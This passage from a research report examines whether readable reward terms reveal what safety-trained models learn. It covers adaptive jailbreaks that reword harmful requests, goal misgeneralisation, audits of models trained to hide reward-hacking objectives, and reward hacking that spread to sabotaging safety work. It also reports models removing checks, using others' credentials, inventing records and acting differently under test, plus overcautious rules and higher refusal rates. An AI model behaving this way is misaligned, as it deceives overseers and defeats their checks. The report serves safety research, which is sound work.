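OpenAI's safe-completions method similarly separates helpfulness from safety, then multiplies the two. Its larger change is that the reward depends on whether the answer itself is safe, whatever the user seems to intend. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply. Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made models safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and also more helpful. The remaining failures were less severe. These results held both in controlled experiments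 and in a comparison of GPT-5 with o3.

These results suggest a weakness in rules about refusal style. The propositions about apologies and tone in OpenAI's earlier rule-based reward are easy to read and grade, but they apply only after a system has decided that the request calls for a refusal. An attacker can change that decision by rewriting a dangerous request in neutral language, and then the reward for a courteous refusal no longer applies. Mu and colleagues also included a penalty for disallowed content, which applies to every type of request. Like safe-completions, this penalty is based on the output, and it probably matters most under attack.

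Style rules still help prevent lectures and needless coldness. But an auditor who saw ten terms about refusals and one about dangerous content could easily overestimate how much of the reward protects against attackers. As far as the public evidence goes, OpenAI's change of method improved safety while leaving fewer terms that an outsider can read. However, the new method was compared with refusal training, so the result doesn't show that fewer terms are better.

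### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Nearly all these tests used attacks prepared in advance. The HarmBench prompts in the QA-LIGN study, for instance, came from attacks on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A low success rate against the trained model may mean that it is robust, or only that prompts designed for another model don't transfer well. An adaptive attacker would instead test prompts on the trained model itself and revise them based on how they fail.

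An adaptive attacker could also study the reward. Someone who knew how QA-LIGN models are trained might tell the model to stop after its draft. With SafeGRPO, an attacker might try to get the model to label a dangerous combination as safe, since training teaches it to answer when it gives that label.

DeepMind's test of Sparrow, where people tried to trick the trained model in conversation, is still the clearest adaptive test of a reward with named rules. No study in the table below let attackers adapt to two models that were trained with the same grader, data and algorithm and differed only in whether the reward had separate terms.

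| Study | What the reward separated | Closest baseline | What else differed | Did the attacks adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Sparrow | Named rules | The original dialogue model | Preference training and a search tool | Yes, people probed the trained model |
| Mu and colleagues | 21 propositions about answers | PPO with a reward model trained on human ratings | Who judged the answers, and the examples used before reinforcement learning | No dedicated jailbreak test |
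| Yuan and colleagues | Helpfulness and safety | Refusal training | The behaviour that training aimed for | No, the main comparisons used fixed prompts |
| Dineen and colleagues | 167 questions under three principles | GRPO with a general reward model | The grader, the emphasis on harmlessness and perhaps the revision bonus | No, the HarmBench attacks targeted the original Llama |
| Rong and colleagues | Format, three safety labels and behaviour | Fine-tuning on example answers | The algorithm, data and reasoning format | No, fixed benchmarks |
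| *RUBAS* | Tool choice, arguments, response and helpfulness | GRPO with one verdict from a safety classifier | The classifier saw no tool calls and had no task labels | No, fixed benchmarks |

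## Does a readable reward show what the model has learned?

An attack can succeed even if the reward graded every training answer correctly. A model can often get the same scores by following quite different rules, and the reward doesn't show which rules the model learned.

### Two aims with the same score

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The model earns 1 point for refusing a dangerous request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. By accident, every dangerous request names a weapon and no harmless one does. Training could then produce either of these models:

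| Request | Refuses if the answer would help someone do harm | Refuses if the request names a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| In training: "How do I build a bomb?" | Refuses (1 point) | Refuses (1 point) |
| In training: "How do I bake bread?" | Answers (1 point) | Answers (1 point) |
| Later: "How did the longbow change medieval warfare?" | Answers | Refuses |
| Later: bomb instructions requested in neutral technical language | Refuses | Answers |

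Both models finish training with 200 points out of 200. The scoring rule is correct and would have given the weapon-word model 0 for both later requests, but training included nothing like them.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to features that predict reward in training but not elsewhere, as the weapon names do here. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in new surroundings still avoids obstacles skilfully but heads for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as behaviour that fits some other goal in a new situation where the model is able to achieve the intended one. This definition doesn't require the model to want anything.

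The condition about ability rules out plain incompetence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. An auditor could ask the weapon-word model to classify the neutral request. If it labels the request dangerous but still gives the instructions, it can recognise the danger. The difference affects the remedy because, as the paper warns, measures that usually help models in unfamiliar situations may be useless or harmful against goal misgeneralisation. For instance, a more capable version of the weapon-word model might give better instructions.

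OpenAI's o3 answered a dangerous request once the wording was neutral. It may have learned something like the weapon-word rule, or it may have failed to detect the danger. Its answers alone don't show which.

Adding reward terms would not necessarily help. Even with terms for politeness, accuracy and disallowed content, the two models would still tie if they answered all the training requests equally well. Adding a question about longbows would separate their scores only slightly, because the weapon-word model would still earn 200 points out of 201. To look for this risk, an inspector needs the training prompts as well as the terms, and should check which simple features distinguish the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones.

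### An audit with a known answer

Usually nobody knows for certain what a model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether an audit reached the right conclusion. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic solved this problem by deliberately training a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

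*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the original model. They first trained it on artificially generated documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. They then fine-tuned it on example answers, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide its objective.

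The replication used the open model Llama 3.3 70B and a simpler second stage. A language model checked which biases applied to each prompt and which of those the answer exploited, and the answer's reward depended on how many it exploited. The researchers then used DPO to train the model towards its high-scoring answers and away from its low-scoring ones. Anyone could read this decomposed reward, because it consisted of a list of named behaviours with a separate verdict on each.

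The DPO training left out five of the biases. When the researchers later tested the model on prompts where those five applied, it exploited them too, and more often than before the training. An inspector who had only the list of rewarded behaviours could have predicted the film recommendations, but not the five behaviours missing from the list. The model seems to have learned something closer to "do whatever reward models favour". An inspector who had also read the documents from the first stage, which described all the biases, could have guessed this.

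The same readable reward also led to different behaviour outside training depending on the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, the exploitation carried over to the held-out biases much less. The comparison is imperfect because only the DPO model also learned from low-scoring answers. Both this model and the original were deliberately given their faults, so neither shows how often ordinary training produces such an objective.

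### What helped the auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave Marks and colleagues' model to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for interpreting the network's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

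*AuditBench* has a broader set of cases: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

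Success also depended on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents about the behaviour and had milder training in concealment, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training in concealment. Tools that examine the network's internals helped somewhat with the easiest group but made the agent slightly worse on the models with stronger concealment. Marks and colleagues' model had learned partly from documents, which may have made it easier for the three teams to catch.

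None of the tools in *AuditBench* gave the agent the training data or the scores behind it, so the results don't show how much such records would help. They do show that an auditor can misread the right evidence. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was sycophantic. An auditor with a table of scores for each reward term could make the same kind of mistake.

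The replication of the hidden-objective model also included training the model not to admit its objective. In automated interviews, the share of conversations in which it did so fell to almost zero, but it exploited the biases about as often as before. Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can hide the misbehaviour without ending it. A reward term called "does not admit to a hidden objective" would have had a nearly perfect pass rate, which an inspector could easily have taken as good news.

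### When cheating spreads

A model can also acquire aims that nobody deliberately gave it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) summarises an example that Anthropic reported in November 2025 (MacDiarmid and colleagues). The researchers gave a model factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where it could cheat. It reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

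Those tasks did not reward sabotage. A log of reward terms might have shown a suspicious jump in the score for completed tasks, but not the behaviour that appeared elsewhere. The timing alone doesn't prove that the cheating caused the wider misbehaviour, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could reduce it with a form of "inoculation prompting". In this method, the training prompts include an instruction to misbehave, which makes the model less likely to misbehave later when the instruction is absent.

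Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and can leave the reward function unchanged. Two training runs could therefore have identical reward terms and weights, and similar scores, yet produce models that behave very differently outside training. An auditor who compared only the rewards would not find the cause.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI measured a related effect. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and tested it before and after, on scales where 1 is the best score. Its HealthBench score fell by 0.35, as expected. Its scores outside medicine fell by about as much: 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment, and 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The experiment used fine-tuning on bad answers, not reward hacking, but it shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior well outside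 the subject it was trained on.

### Does a narrow rule teach the wrong lesson?

If training on one behaviour changes others, a narrow rule could do harm even when the model follows it exactly, as Anthropic argues about its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) still grants that clear rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. When announcing the constitution, Anthropic also accepted that rules can make a model's actions more "testable". Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour.

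For most other behaviour, Anthropic prefers to teach values and judgement, and to explain the rules it does use. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even in unusual cases where that isn't in the person's interest. A model that learned to follow this rule might also learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself before helping people, and act that way in quite different conversations.

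Real reward terms can look much like this example. OpenAI's propositions for soft refusals included encouraging the user to seek professional help, but they applied only to requests that called for a soft refusal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the policy learned to add far more safety disclaimers, and judges without the rubric rated it slightly less safe. That fits Anthropic's worry about a change in character, but the policy's answers also became longer and made more false claims, which explains the lower rating at least as well. Askell and colleagues describe the change in character as a risk and did not measure it.

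Some later evidence supports explaining the rules. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which found that documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's results on new tests more than demonstrations alone. This doesn't show that values work better than rules when the developer explains both.

### One general principle against several specific ones

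An older Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), came closer to comparing specific principles with a general one. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of answers according to a written principle, then trained a preference model (a reward model, in the terms used here) on the comparisons. One version used principles aimed at five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. Each trait had four principles, and the researchers picked one at random for each comparison because earlier work had found that variety made the preference model more robust. The other version used principles based only on what was best for humanity.

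Multiple-choice questions then tested the preference models on these and related traits. The general version did well, but slightly worse than the version trained on the specific traits. It also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human ratings.

The researchers then used the general preference model as the reward for training a 175-billion-parameter assistant. Crowdworkers judged it almost as harmless as an assistant trained with written principles that targeted conventional harms. It was also much less likely to state a desire for power, which those principles did not address. So a broad principle can cover some of what a list leaves out. But only large models generalised this way, and the specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

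An auditor can easily read the general principle but learns very little from it about how the model will apply it. Kundu and colleagues concede that the principle leaves important questions of value to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to notice before release.

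The experiment compared the instructions used to make the training data. It does not test decomposed rewards, because both versions ended up as a preference model that gives each answer one score. Many of the tests also measured what models said about themselves rather than what they did.

### Broad traits from specific criteria

In their June 2026 paper that measured the effects of bad medical advice, Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour can spread. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested those traits in 12 fields. These conversations replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the normal mixture alone.

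The model with the trait training did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After a correction for testing so many things at once, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. A further model received trait training only in conversations about health, and it improved on tests that had nothing to do with health. Higher scores are better here:

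| Test outside health | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the other three are significant. A reader of criteria for medical conversations would not have predicted that the model would cheat less at programming. So a readable reward can fail to show good effects of training as well as bad ones.

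The content of the reward did matter, because the trait conversations alone did not produce the effect. In another run, the researchers kept those conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of the ten evaluations compared, while the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven.

Refusals explain part of the improvement but not most of it. On everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and on the alignment evaluations it rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. On prompts that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

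The trait model's behaviour also worsened less under harmful prompting and fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average over five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait model's score for general misalignment dropped by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model in that test. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the extra resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general.

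The study's baseline was ordinary training, not training on a list of rules, so these results don show that broad traits work better than narrow rules. The rewards were also quite specific in practice. Each conversation came with its own written criteria. For one about a treatment for Crohn's disease, they included credit for clearly retracting a claim the model could not verify and a penalty for invented citations. An inspector could read those criteria just as easily as OpenAI's older propositions about refusals. The training was broad because it used many such criteria in many situations.

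Nobody has yet settled the dispute with a direct test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* noted that no direct comparison of OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's existed. A useful comparison would train matched models on the same prompts with the same grader. One model's reward would apply a short list of fixed rules to every answer, and the other's would apply criteria written for each situation to express a broader trait. Researchers would then test both models on subjects not covered in training. Until then, developers have good reason to vary the situations in training but no strong reason to give up readable criteria.

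### Testing the model alongside the reward

Reward terms can still help auditors choose their tests. For each term, an auditor can ask what else a model might have learned that would earn the same grades, then look for a prompt where the two would lead to different answers. Here are some invented examples:

| Reward term | What the model might have learned instead | A prompt that would show the difference |
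|---|---|---|
| Recommends professional help when the user needs it | Recommend it in every emotional conversation | A user describes crying with joy at a wedding |
| Admits uncertainty | Hedge every statement | A user asks whether the Earth orbits the Sun |
| Asks before deleting files | Ask whenever the word "delete" appears | A user asks an agent to "tidy up" a folder |

Testing a few hundred such prompts can reveal common failures but will miss most rare ones. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a test with 300 answers has about a 3% chance of catching it. A training run that produced a million answers would contain about 100 cases, and a monitor that detected half of them would flag about 50.

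*How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI tracks flags of this kind from step to step during reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses them to investigate how training contributes to a worrying behaviour, and to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In August 2026, it said that its monitoring had concentrated on the training and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. If flags become more common while every reward term's score improves, the terms probably don't cover the misbehaviour, or the graders are missing it. If flags become rarer, the model may be behaving better, or the monitor may be detecting less, especially if training penalises whatever raises a flag. For that reason, it makes sense to keep some checks out of the reward.

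OpenAI also runs AI auditors that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an auditor finds a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and adds a new test.

Tests before release can still miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed in a model built for long tasks. Staff were already using the model on a limited basis. OpenAI paused access, then added tests, monitoring of whole sessions and more controls for users before it restored limited use.

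Models may also recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour, sometimes for the worse. In one case, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this problem in their own results. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used privacy-protected data from real conversations. The trait model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16, but its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Some of the larger gain could come from the model recognising artificial tests, although ordinary conversations may also give a model fewer chances to misbehave.
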